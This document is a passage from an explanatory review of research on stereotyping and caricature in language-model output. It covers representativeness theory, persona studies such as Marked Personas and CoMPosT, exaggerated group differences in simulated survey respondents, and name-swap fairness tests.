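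A *caricature* both individuates and exaggerates. Readers can tell it from a generic text, but it displays a group's marked traits instead of responding to the topic. A vivid portrait can individuate without exaggerating. For example, if a record reviewer always discusses the vinyl pressing, a text that mentions this habit is both distinctive and accurate. A model writes a caricature if it knows only that the reviewer is a man of sixty and fills the review with turntables and complaints about streaming, hardly mentioning the album.

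### How a rare trait comes to stand for a group

Bordalo and colleagues explain stereotypes by *representativeness*, a mental shortcut that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in the 1970s. Asked what hair colour Irish people have, people tend to answer an easier question, namely which hair colour sets the Irish apart. A trait comes to mind more easily the higher its ratio

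P(trait | group) / P(trait | comparison group),

and people then overestimate how common it is. In one version of the theory, the share of the group that people believe to have a trait is proportional to

P(trait | group) × ratio^θ,

where θ is the strength of the distortion. At θ = 0, beliefs are accurate.

The paper's main example is the stereotype that Florida residents are elderly. Bordalo and colleagues take the age shares from the 2010 census. The last two columns of this table show the results of applying the formula to those shares.

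| Age | Florida | United States | Ratio | Believed share, θ = 1 | Believed share, θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 24.0% | 26.9% | 0.89 | 21.0% | 15.0% |
| 20–44 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 0.94 | 29.3% | 23.5% |
| 45–64 | 27.0% | 26.4% | 1.02 | 27.1% | 25.5% |
| 65 and over | 17.4% | 13.1% | 1.33 | 22.6% | 36.0% |

People over 65 are the smallest of Florida's four age groups but have the highest ratio. At θ = 3, an observer would think they were the largest group.

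The theory predicts the worst errors where groups are most alike. If two groups have the same common traits and the same rare ones, the trait that best distinguishes one from the other will be uncommon in at least one of them. If the groups differ greatly, the most distinctive trait is also the most common one, which is why "Swedes are blond" works fairly well. The distinctive trait also depends on the comparison group, so the Irish stand out for red hair when compared with other Europeans but for being Catholic when compared with the Scots.

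The team used cartoon children to test the role of the comparison group. For 15 seconds, participants saw 25 girls, 13 in T-shirts of one colour and 12 in another, beside 25 boys. For some participants, the boys wore the same mix of colours. For others, the boys' rarer colour was different from the girls', so each group had a colour the other lacked. Participants wrongly named the girls' rarer colour as their most common 35% of the time in the first condition and 46% in the second, although the girls' shirts were the same in both. Results varied across the series of experiments, with 8 of 11 samples in the predicted direction.

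Bordalo and colleagues also compared what American liberals and conservatives think with what people believe they think. People overestimated the gap in 109 of 111 comparisons, by an average of 0.62 points on scales of six or seven. For example, conservatives rated the moral relevance of caring for someone weak or vulnerable at 4.21 out of 6, but people guessed 3.15. The exaggeration was just as large when people were asked about a "typical" liberal or conservative as when they were asked where the Democratic and Republican parties stood. This matters because a party's position may be more extreme than its average voter's. Politics may still be an especially favourable case for the theory, since many studies have found beliefs about race and gender to be roughly accurate, as Bordalo and colleagues note.

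Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, applied the theory to six language models. They used a formula from Bordalo and colleagues for the average position that people attribute to a group:

believed average = true average + γ × (true average − other group's true average).

A γ of 0 means an accurate belief, and a γ of 0.5 for both groups would double the gap between them. When asked to place the two American parties on political issues, people had an average γ of 0.44, while the models' averages ranged from 0.59 to 1.66. The values varied widely from issue to issue. On a questionnaire about moral values, one small model, Llama 3 8B, had a negative γ, while the other five were at or above zero. Most of the models therefore erred in the same direction as people, and on political issues they erred more on average.

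### The same formula in beliefs and in training

The weighting in the Florida table has the same form as the optimum of the reward that Nam and colleagues use, with θ in place of the steering strength λ. The denominators also match, because both compare the group with everyone, including the group itself. Suppose the only information a model has about a user is "I live in Florida", and it tailors its answers to the four age brackets in exactly the census proportions. Full training at λ = 10 would raise the share of answers meant for people over 65 from 17% to 83%.

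Bordalo and colleagues show that if two groups have the same average but one is more varied, people exaggerate that group's variation. They suggest that immigrants, for instance, may seem either unskilled or very skilled. A distinctiveness reward would likewise push answers to the more varied group toward both extremes and away from the middle, where many of its members are.

The analogy is limited, though, because the theory concerns whether beliefs are true, while the reward applies to answers, which can be useful or useless. A high ratio is not in itself a sign of stereotyping, since a reply in Spanish has a very high ratio for a user who asked for Spanish.

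The exaggeration also differs in strength. In the version of the theory that best fit the political data, people forget only the two or three least representative positions on a scale, which Bordalo and colleagues call a moderate departure from accuracy. In training, the developer sets the strength and can set it well above a moderate level.

The most serious disanalogy is that the theory assumes people remember the true frequencies and distort them in recall. A language model starts from probabilities learned from text, which may be wrong before any reward is applied. Zhao and colleagues gave their pictures to GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B Vision. When GPT-4o mini answered as a Republican or as a Democrat, its interpretations were nearly impossible to tell apart (51% accuracy). When it predicted what Republicans and Democrats would see, accuracy rose to 90%, compared with 65% for people's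 predictions. For its predictions about introverts and extroverts, accuracy was 99.9%. The predicted differences did not exaggerate any difference in real people's answers, and they persisted after the team fine-tuned models on those answers. Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination".

GPT-4o mini was also the classifier behind these accuracies, and it may recognize its own stereotypes more easily than people's. But when Llama was the classifier, it still identified the party correctly from 84% of GPT-4o mini's political predictions, compared with only 57% of people's. A reward based on such a model's probabilities could amplify a difference that does not exist. Answering a user may also be closer to the prediction task than to the role-play, since the model has to predict what someone in the group would want.

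### Flattering words that mark a group

Much of the early evidence on stereotypes in generated text comes from portraits of imaginary people. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 requests such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They collected 2,700 portraits covering 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender. They looked for words that were significantly more frequent in a group's portraits than in those of the *unmarked* group, which is the group English texts tend to treat as the default (white people for ethnicity, men for gender). Like the representativeness ratio, this method compares frequencies across groups, so it finds what is distinctive about a group's portraits, whether or not it is common in them.

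For white people, the distinctive words were mostly plain descriptions, such as "blue", "blonde" and "freckles". For Black people, they included "strength", "resilience" and "community", for Asian women "petite" and "delicate", and for Middle Eastern people "headscarf" and "religious". None of the top words was negative, so a filter for insults would not have caught them. But together they give each group a stock character, such as the strong Black woman who withstands everything. Cheng and colleagues cite research that links this ideal to psychological distress and poor health.

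The team also compared the models' portraits of Black and white people with descriptions that people had written for the same kind of request. The models used more words from published lists of stereotypes than the people did, but only words that sound positive. The lists are a crude measure, since GPT-3.5's portraits of white people contained more words from the list of Black stereotypes, such as "tall" and "athletic", than its portraits of Black people did.

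Some of the distinctive words contradict older stereotypes. In GPT-3.5's output, "independent" was distinctive only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. Cheng and colleagues suspect this was a side effect of efforts to reduce bias, though OpenAI had not disclosed enough about its methods to check. Singling out women as independent still implies that independence is remarkable in a woman.

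A model asked only to describe a member of a group has little to write about except the group. Some of the marked words, such as "curly" or "Asian", are therefore to be expected. A stronger test would give the model another topic and check whether it discusses that topic.

### Measuring caricature in model output

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) ran such a test and proposed the first measure of caricature in model output. The name stands for context, model, persona and topic, the four things that define a simulated comment. They took their two criteria, individuation and exaggeration, from Perkins's 1975 definition of caricature.

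Suppose GPT-4 has to write a nonbinary person's online forum comment about how to read guitar music. The measure compares such comments with two kinds of default text. The first comes from the same request with "a person" in place of the nonbinary person, and shows what an ordinary comment on the topic looks like. The second comes from a request that leaves out the topic, and shows what the model writes when given only the speaker's identity. The team generated 100 comments of each kind.

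1. To measure individuation, they trained a classifier to tell the nonbinary person's comments on guitar music from those of "a person", using the embeddings of the texts. Its accuracy on comments that it had not seen is the score. At 50%, the comments cannot be told apart, so they are not caricatures.
2. They found the words that distinguish the comments with only a persona from those with only a topic, and the reverse. Subtracting the average embedding of the topic words from that of the persona words gives a direction, the *persona–topic axis*.
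3. To measure exaggeration, they calculated how closely the comments align with this axis and rescaled the result:

exaggeration = (alignment of target − alignment of topic-only text) / (alignment of persona-only text − alignment of topic-only text).

A score of 0 means that the comments have the same alignment as topic-only text about guitar music, and a score of 1 means that they have the same alignment as persona-only text. If the alignments were −0.2 for topic-only text, 0.4 for persona-only text and 0.1 for the comments, the score would be 0.5, because 0.1 is halfway between −0.2 and 0.4.

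The study used 15 personas: one for each of five ethnicities, three genders, three political positions and three ages, plus the plain "person". In the forum setting, the personas commented on everyday subjects and public controversies, each in a general and a specific version. In the interview setting, they answered 30 questions from opinion polls.

The nonbinary, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had among the five highest exaggeration scores in both the forum and the interview. The Black persona was also in the top five in the forum, as was the 80-year-old persona in the interview. When commenting on guitar music, the nonbinary persona wrote about expressing itself beyond the limits of gender and about how accepting guitarists are. The male persona wrote that a guide with step-by-step explanations had helped it to read music. On cars, the nonbinary persona praised gender-neutral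 design, and the male persona praised the fuel efficiency of a Honda Civic.

General topics such as health, education and relationships produced more exaggeration than specific ones. The scores fell as the topic of health became more specific in five steps, from the single word to a detailed question about mental health. This is probably because a one-word topic gives the model little to respond to, so it relies more on the persona.

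These results are for one model from 2023. They also lack a human baseline, so they cannot show how much real nonbinary people would mention gender in the same situation. The wording "A nonbinary person posted the following comment" suggests more strongly than "a man posted" that the poster's gender is relevant or visible in the post. Some of the exaggeration may therefore come from a reasonable reading of an odd request.

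The measure can also miss stereotypes that fit the topic, because it only detects a persona that displaces the topic. Comments by "a woman" had low exaggeration scores, although Cheng and colleagues found several gender stereotypes in them. Without a topic, GPT-4 had the woman review a vacuum cleaner and the man review phones and laptops, so the words that defined the woman's end of the axis included "vacuum", "suction" and "skin". Suppose the topic is holidays and the woman writes about cooking for the whole family while her husband watches football. The comment is stereotyped, but it would get a low score because it is about holidays, not vacuum cleaners.

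### From individuation to exaggeration

The argument that distinctiveness rewards push models toward caricature runs as follows.

1. A distinctiveness reward favours answers that set the user apart.
2. Training on it therefore makes answers easier to tell apart, which raises individuation.
3. When the user context contains an identity cue, the features that best set the model's answers apart are the group's marked traits. (This premise needs evidence.)
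4. The trained model displays these traits at the expense of responding to the request.
5. So the training produces caricatures.

The first premise is true by definition. The second follows mathematically if training makes reasonable progress toward its optimum. The classifier in CoMPosT measures nearly the same thing as the reward, since both depend on how well the answer reveals who it was for.

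The third premise depends on what a particular model has learned and what its context contains, so no formula can establish it. *Marked Personas* and *CoMPosT* make it plausible because they found that marked traits distinguished portraits and simulated comments. But both used persona prompts, which provide only indirect evidence about answers to users, and neither rewarded distinctiveness.

CoMPosT also provides evidence that individuation doesn't always bring exaggeration. In the interview setting, the classifier recognized every persona with an average accuracy above 95%, yet exaggeration varied between personas and was generally about as low as it was for specific topics in the forum setting. Answers can be easy to tell apart because they differ in opinion, depth or vocabulary. For example, an explanation of random variables for a mathematician would be easy to distinguish from one for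 a seventh-grader, and neither would have to be a caricature.

A richer context may not weaken the third premise, even though a model that knows someone's hobbies and profession has other ways to be distinctive. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) used an American election survey to create as many as 500 simulated users, who shared posts and followed each other. With full profiles, the network split almost completely by party. The researchers then removed the lists of people and groups that each user loved or hated, the party label and the past vote, but kept demographics, ideology and main political concerns. Ties between the parties became more common and approached the levels in real Twitter networks. Adding non-political preferences did not reduce polarization.

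Michailidis and colleagues suggest that a survey records people's opinions but not how much they care about them, and that a profile turns every answer into an instruction that always applies. If models treat user profiles in the same way, an identity cue could outweigh many facts that are more useful. However, the simulated users were choosing whom to follow, which is more political than asking for help with a recipe, and a line such as "You hate Donald Trump" is much more explicit than a name or a dialect.

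The fourth premise depends partly on the third, but it also requires that the traits detract from the answer. Since the reward does not measure usefulness, the only pressure to stay on topic comes from the reference model and any other reward the developer adds. A small push toward the traits might add one unnecessary remark to a good explanation, while a stronger one might replace the explanation, as when Context Steering turned Newton's second law into a story about a police officer.

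Researchers could test the third premise directly by comparing a model's answers to users whose context includes an identity cue, before and after training on a distinctiveness reward. They would need to measure individuation, marked traits and usefulness separately. If marked traits increased and usefulness did not, the premise would hold for that model. They would also need answers or choices from real members of the group the cue indicates, to know how much of the difference was justified.

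## Role-played people compared with real ones

Opinion surveys record what real members of many groups think, so researchers can use them to check whether a model exaggerates when it plays those people. CoMPosT could not check this because it had no human comments to compare with. In the closest comparison, a researcher builds each persona from a real respondent's profile and has the model answer questions that the respondent has already answered.

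A simulated survey can match a population's overall answers while getting individual people's answers wrong. If 60% of Americans favour a policy, a model may reproduce the 60% but attribute the support to the wrong Americans. Researchers therefore compare simulated and real respondents on individual answers, the overall share of each answer, and how strongly answers depend on group membership. Stereotypes show up mainly in the last of these.

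### Variation between groups and within them

The variance of a set of answers is their average squared distance from the mean. When the respondents belong to groups, it splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance between groups + average variance within groups.

The variance between groups depends on how far each group's mean lies from the overall mean. The variance within groups depends on how far people lie from the mean of their own group. Statisticians call the between-group share of the total η² (eta squared):

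η² = variance between groups / total variance.

At 0, knowing someone's group does not help to predict their answer. At 1, it settles the answer completely.

In an invented example, five members of group A and five of group B rate their trust in banks from 0 to 10, and a model then role-plays all ten people.

| | Group A | Group B | Variance between | Variance within | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
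| Real people | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 6% |
| Model | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 2.25 | 0.40 | 85% |

The average of all ten ratings is 5.5 in both rows, so checking only that average would not reveal a problem. But the gap between the group means has grown from 1 point to 3, and the variance within each group has shrunk to a tenth of what it was among the real people. Several of the real members of A trust banks more than several members of B do, while in the model's version every member of A trusts banks less than every member of B.

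Tripling the gap alone would raise η² to 36%, and reducing the variety within groups alone would raise it to 38%. A high η² can therefore occur even when the gap is correct, so one has to check the gap separately. The term "flattening" also needs a qualifier, because this model flattens the variety within groups but exaggerates the difference between them.

One of the most consistent findings about simulated respondents is that their answers vary less than real people's. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers validate such simulations, lists six comparisons that found less variance in models' answers than in people's. It also cites large replications of experiments, in which the simulated effects were larger on average than the human ones. In one data set analysed in *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), the standard deviation of the model's answers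 was typically about half that of people's, and it was smaller for 92.4% of the outcomes. For 28 outcomes, the model gave every simulated person the same answer.

### The stereotyping index

*When Synthetic Users Fail*, by Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), is the most direct test of whether models exaggerate differences between groups. They used ten questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a survey of American attitudes, and sixteen from the World Values Survey (WVS), which they analysed for 63 countries. For each question, they drew the profiles of about 100 real respondents and had four models predict each person's answer. The profiles included political views and party for the GSS and country for the WVS. One version of the prompt asked for a single answer, and another asked for the probability of every possible answer.

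An accuracy figure means little without a simple baseline, so Chen and colleagues built predictors that use no language model. The main one is a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics, or among a broader group if too few people match. They built it from half of the respondents and tested it on the other half. The table below shows the results for the single-answer prompt. The stereotyping index is η² for the model minus η² for real people, so a positive value means that group membership predicts the model's answers better than it predicts real people's.

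| | Correct answers, GSS | Correct answers, WVS | Median index, GSS | Median index, WVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% | +0.048 | +0.087 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% | +0.081 | +0.107 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% | +0.026 | +0.030 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% | +0.051 | +0.136 |

No model beat the lookup table on either survey, and on the GSS a standard statistical model (logistic regression) reached 62.2%. Many WVS questions have ten-point scales, which make an exact match hard, but the models also did worse than the table when near misses earned partial credit. The models were much better at matching overall distributions. Three of the four came very close to the real spread of answers on the GSS when the prompt asked for probabilities.

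Some effects are much larger than the medians. Political views explain about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in a model's answers. Among real people, the share with "a great deal" of confidence ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. Politics explains more of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles, about 10%, but it explains 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. A measure that treats the answers as unordered categories was also higher for the models than for people, so the result doesn't depend on treating the answers as numbers.

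Some of this may come from asking for a single answer. The best guess about anyone is the most common answer among similar people. If 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement, the best guess is "agree" for everyone in the first group and "disagree" for everyone in the second. A predictor that knew the true shares would also remove all the variety within the groups. Asking for probabilities avoids this problem. When Chen and colleagues did so, the index stayed positive. It fell from 0.136 to 0.054 for the larger Llama on the WVS, but for Sonnet it hardly changed on the WVS and rose on the GSS.

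Small samples can inflate the index too. The human η² came from the full surveys, but the models answered for only about 100 respondents per question. If 100 people fall into seven political groups and politics has no effect on their answers, chance differences between the groups still produce an η² of about 6% on average. That is small compared with 67%, but it is as large as several of the medians in the table. The questions with very large effects are therefore better evidence of stereotyping than the medians.

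Narrow answers cannot account for the largest effects either. Halving the standard deviation within each political group would raise η² for confidence in banks from 1.5% to about 6%. If the gaps between groups also grew to 2.3 times their real size, η² would reach about 24%. Reaching 67% would require even larger gaps, even less variety within groups, or both.

### What a wrong picture of groups costs

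Companies use simulated respondents to decide which part of the public to target, so Chen and colleagues also measured gaps between segments of the population directly. For each question, they compared the segments with the largest and smallest shares of people at the high end of the scale. Sonnet's median gap was 2.3 times the real one on the GSS and 2.5 times on the WVS. Across all four models, the medians ranged from 1.3 to 4.1 times on the GSS and from 2.0 to 4.7 times on the WVS. Chen and colleagues summarize this as a two- to fourfold inflation.

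Sonnet also misidentified the most extreme segment in 50% of the GSS comparisons and 72% of the WVS ones. This does little harm where the real segments barely differ, but it is worse to show a division that does not exist. In 28% of the WVS comparisons for Sonnet, and up to 41% for other models, real segments differed by at most 10 percentage points while the model's differed by at least 25. For example, real people with different education levels differed by under 5 points on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, but the model's answers differed by 74 points. Sampling noise probably inflates these figures, since the gap between the highest and lowest of several small groups tends to come out too large by chance, but it is unlikely to produce a gap of 74 points.

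Sonnet had a higher index than the less capable Haiku, and the large Llama had a higher index than the small one. The small Llama's low score is only weak evidence in its favor, because a model that answered at random would also score low, and the small Llama was the least accurate on the GSS. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large American election survey and found that larger models generally predicted opinions better. Both findings can be true, because a model that relies more heavily on someone's party can guess more opinions correctly while overstating how much party matters.

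Details that should be irrelevant also affected the answers. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, about 10% of the Claude models' answers on the GSS changed, compared with 1% to 3% when they repeated the same prompt. Shor and colleagues found that reordering the facts about respondents could shift estimates of public opinion by more than ten percentage points.

None of the models in these comparisons was trained with a distinctiveness reward. Their exaggeration came from ordinary training and the persona prompts, so the results cannot show how much such a reward would add. But if models exaggerate in the same way when they answer real people, MIPO would start from group differences that are already too large. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another group of equal size want a certain kind of answer. At λ = 1, a model that starts from these figures ends at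 60% and 40%, while one that starts from an exaggerated 70% and 30% ends at 84% and 16%.

### Too much or too little difference between countries

Whether a model exaggerates or flattens the differences between groups can depend on the prompt. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured this for countries.

1. For each question, find the share of each country's respondents who chose each answer.
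2. Average these shares over the countries, giving every country the same weight.
3. Measure how far each country's answers lie from this average. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common.
4. Average the result over countries and questions, then divide it by the same figure for real respondents.

A result of 100% means that the simulated countries differ from each other as much as the real ones do. Lower values mean that the simulation flattens the differences between countries, and higher values mean that it exaggerates them. Chae and colleagues call the higher values "caricature", but the measure covers only the size of the differences, not whether a group's traits have displaced the topic.

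Four open-weight models each simulated 300 respondents per country, who answered six World Values Survey questions in six countries and took a personality test in three. The prompt greatly affected the results.

| What the persona prompt contained | Differences between countries, as a share of the human level |
|---|---|
| Only that the person was born and lives in the country | 184–501% |
| A one-line persona, assigned to the country and expanded into a profile | 44–99% |
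| A detailed persona with demographics, personality, beliefs and lifestyle | 14–59% |

The percentages make the distortion look larger than it is, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the differences. When Chae and colleagues stretched the real differences between countries to 1.5 times their size, the divergence rose to between 231% and 254%. A range of 184% to 501% therefore implies differences about 1.4 to 2.2 times the real ones, similar to Sonnet's gaps in the study by Chen and colleagues.

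When a persona specifies only a country, the model has nothing else to base its answers on, so it is not surprising that the country had too much influence. The result for detailed personas is harder to interpret because the researchers drew personal attributes from the same fixed list for every country, without adjusting for the national population. A simulated Kenyan was therefore as likely as a simulated German to have any given belief or way of life. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the flattening. Detailed personas with attributes typical of their country might preserve more of the real differences between countries.

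### Why ordinary accuracy scores miss this

The usual fidelity scores compare each simulated country with the same country in the real survey and average the errors. Two simulations can get the same score even if they differ greatly in how countries compare with each other. In the following invented example, 55% of people in country 1 and 45% in country 2 agree with a statement.

| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Average error | Country 1 minus country 2 |
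|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 55% | 45% | – | 10 points |
| Model P | 75% | 75% | 25 points | 0 points |
| Model Q | 80% | 70% | 25 points | 10 points |
| Model R | 85% | 65% | 25 points | 20 points |
| Model S | 70% | 80% | 25 points | −10 points |

All four models overstate agreement by 25 points on average. Model P removes the difference between the countries, Q preserves it, R doubles it and S reverses it.

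Chae and colleagues confirmed this by altering the real data. When they moved every country's answers a fifth of the way toward the average, the differences between countries fell to 62% of their original level on the WVS questions, but the resulting error was 0.5% as large as a language model's typical error on those questions. Even removing all the differences between countries produced an error 9.3% as large as the typical one. The models' other mistakes were so large that losing national differences had little effect on the total error. As a result, the detailed personas had the lowest Jensen–Shannon error in six of the eight combinations of model and survey, although they flattened the differences most in all eight.

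The new measure can also miss errors, because it uses distances from the average and ignores their direction. In the invented example, it gives models Q and S the same score, although S has the countries the wrong way round. A model can also score well when its answers are inaccurate. With the one-line personas, Gemma 3 4B scored 99% on the WVS questions, but its error was almost four times that of the most accurate combination in the study. Chae and colleagues suggest also checking whether the simulated countries come in the right order.

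### Whether the differences point the right way

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), a Korean study of simulated political debate, checked role-played demographic groups against real ones. In the study, 640 Korean personas chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions, four about the environment and four about the country's low birth rate. Their answers were compared with two national surveys of about 3,000 people each. The main model, GPT-6-sol, is much newer than those in most of this research.

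In 110 comparisons, the surveys showed one group favouring a position more than another. The personas matched the direction in 49, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in 10, which is about what chance would produce. For example, real people aged 60 and over were slightly more likely than those under 30 to prefer penalties and law enforcement to voluntary efforts on the environment (53% against 49%). Among the personas, those aged 60 and over were the age group least likely to prefer penalties and law enforcement, at 32%.

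Many of these real differences are small, and a survey can get the direction of a small difference wrong. But the personas did no better on the 39 differences larger than 5 percentage points, matching the direction of 14 and reversing 19. None of the six models in the study matched the direction in most of the 110 comparisons.

The personas also varied less within groups than real people did. Jang and colleagues compared pairs of the same sex, age group, education and region on a question from the original survey that asks for two choices. Pairs of personas picked the same two options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for pairs of real people. Giving the personas a full life story brought their answers no closer to public opinion than giving them four demographic facts. The average error on the eight questions was 31 points with the life story, 30 with the four facts and 41 with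 no persona.

Other studies found the direction more reliable. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a test with preregistered hypotheses, in which simulated respondents predicted which questions would separate groups, and in which direction, for three of the four group divisions. These simulated respondents too agreed with each other more than real people did.

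Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, found that group differences in models' answers had the right direction and about the right size. They gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees who had answered questionnaires about work, then changed one fact in a profile at a time. Changing whether the person was a manager moved the models' answers by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with a difference of 0.46 between real managers and other employees. For education, the figures were 0.33 and 0.44. Changing the person's gender moved the answers by only 0.06, so the models did not introduce a large gender gap.

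The human sample had only 263 people, so the estimates of the real differences are imprecise, but the results suggest that models do not exaggerate every group difference. The largest exaggerations in these studies concern politics and nationality, perhaps because people write much more about how parties and countries differ than about how Lithuanian managers and their staff differ in their attitudes to work.

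### Playing a partisan

Political party is the group label with the most evidence of exaggeration in role-play. Before placing their simulated users on a social network, Michailidis and colleagues gave them a standard questionnaire about the two American parties, which included rating their feelings toward each party from 0 to 100. The gap between the ratings of one's own party and the other party was 15 points larger for the simulated users than for the survey respondents they were based on.

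Removing the lists of loves and hates from the personas brought the gap into line with the survey. Also removing the party label and past vote made it too small. The researchers had written "You love…" for any rating of 90 or more and "You hate…" for any rating of 10 or less, which may explain why the lists affected ratings so strongly.

Correcting the ratings left other errors in place. With full personas, the role-played users attributed every good trait on the questionnaire to their own party and every bad one to the other. Removing the loves and hates from the personas barely changed this, and the contrast weakened only when the party label was also removed. No version of the persona matched all the real data that Michailidis and colleagues used for comparison. Their main results come from GPT-4o mini, though they report the same pattern in three other models.

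*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) compares simulated political users with the real users they imitate. It reports that models amplify a person's most prominent traits, and do so unevenly across the political spectrum. According to a summary of this work by Michailidis and colleagues, right-leaning users were more likely than left-leaning ones to become caricatures, and giving the model more of a user's political posts made the simulation more extreme.

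Shor and colleagues found the same heavy reliance on party across all the policy issues they studied. The models used respondents' other characteristics much less accurately. Relying on party works best for typical partisans, and accuracy fell substantially for rarer combinations such as Black Republicans. Party and race suggest different answers for a Black Republican, and a model that follows either stereotype misses what is particular to people who belong to both groups.

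Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, also found the largest changes in small groups. They asked two small models the questions from the American World Values Survey, with and without eight demographic facts about each respondent. Adding the facts changed overall accuracy from 37.0% to 36.6% for one model and from 39.1% to 39.8% for the other. Small groups are harder to measure, so some of their large changes may be noise.

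Exaggerated links also appear outside demographics. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) reports a much stronger link between believing false claims and sharing them in simulated surveys about misinformation than among real people. Statistical models also explained far more of the variation in the simulated answers than in the human ones. Simulated people are more consistent than real people, who may share a story they doubt or vote for a party they dislike.

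### Insiders, outsiders and names

Most of these studies used fixed answer options, which cannot show how a model describes a group's experience. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, collected free-form answers from 3,200 participants. For each of 16 American identities, members of the group wrote about themselves and outsiders wrote while imitating them. The researchers then used six measures of similarity to test which set was closer to the answers of four models from 2023.

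When asked what it is like to have a given identity in America, the models often gave answers closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the answers of people with that identity. This happened in 23 of 24 combinations of model and measure for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. On political questions, the effect remained for people with impaired vision and nonbinary people but mostly disappeared for white people. When playing a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 began its answer about immigration by mentioning that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. There was no clear effect when the models judged whether a message was offensive.

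Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training text. Writers rarely state their own identity, so when a text mentions one, an outsider may well have written it. This could also explain why white people had such a high score, since white Americans don't often comment on being white.

Within almost every group, the models' answers also varied less than people's did. In 100 answers to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, did not solve this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

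Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to training that rewards likely text. That explanation seems incomplete, because the usual training loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the real frequencies of all answers, including rare ones. Later preference training can make the answers more lopsided, as in the example where 60% of annotators liked direct answers. Yet one of the four models was trained on a version of its data with moralizing and refusals removed, and its answers were also less varied than people's.

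Some researchers add identities to prompts only to get a wider range of ideas. The study found that this doesn't require demographic labels. Random personas with details such as a cat named George and a favourite meal gave the widest range of answers for three of the four models, and star signs or personality types did well for the fourth.

When Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, the answers were often closer to what Black men and women had written about themselves, though not for every model. Names made less difference for white men and women. Names probably help because they often appear next to text that their owners wrote, whereas group labels more often appear in text about the group.

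## Identity cues in users' requests

A name in a prompt can also be the user's own. The model then has to answer Darnell Pierre rather than speak for him, and researchers can't use survey data to check whether its answer is right. So they use a *swap test*, in which they send the same request twice, change only the identity cue, and compare the answers.

Suppose a tenant asks a model, "My landlord won't return my deposit. What can I do?" One version of the request is under the name Emily and another is under the name Lakisha, or one is in standard American English and the other is in African American English. The tone of the answers may differ, with one tenant getting simpler words or more sympathy. The recommendations may differ, with Emily hearing about small claims court and Lakisha about a free legal clinic. Accuracy or effort may differ, with one answer giving the wrong deadline or leaving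 out a step. The model may also be less willing to help one tenant, such as by refusing to draft a letter to the landlord, or less willing to disagree with one, such as by assuring them that the landlord has broken the law without asking what the lease says.

The correct deadline is the same whoever asks, so a consistent difference in accuracy between groups of users is a fault. A difference in recommendations is harder to judge, because people in different circumstances may need different advice. Dialect is harder to swap than a name because it changes the wording of the request, and a careless translation can change what the user is asking for.

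### Separating the cue from chance

A single pair of answers is weak evidence, because a model can answer the same person differently on two tries. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, discusses a request for "5" projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT read it both ways, in proportions that varied with the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the difference between the names disappeared.

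Suppose the model reads "ECE" as education in 60% of its answers to Ashley and 40% of its answers to Brian. In a random pair of answers, the chance that Ashley gets education and Brian gets engineering is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The chance of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so the net rate of stereotyped pairs is 20%, which is also the difference between 60% and 40%. If both users got education half the time, a quarter of pairs would still look stereotyped, but another quarter would look reversed, so the net rate would be zero.

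Eloundou and colleagues used this net rate to measure harmful stereotypes, with a language model as the judge. When the team included which group had received each answer, the judge classified almost any difference as a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after the team swapped the group labels. The team therefore hid the groups and had the judge decide which group would stereotypically get each answer.

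### Names in everyday requests

The study used 1.1 million English requests from ChatGPT subscribers, along with public collections of chats. The team generated new answers to the first message of a chat as if the user had a different name. It left out later messages because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a user's name in about 15% of chats.

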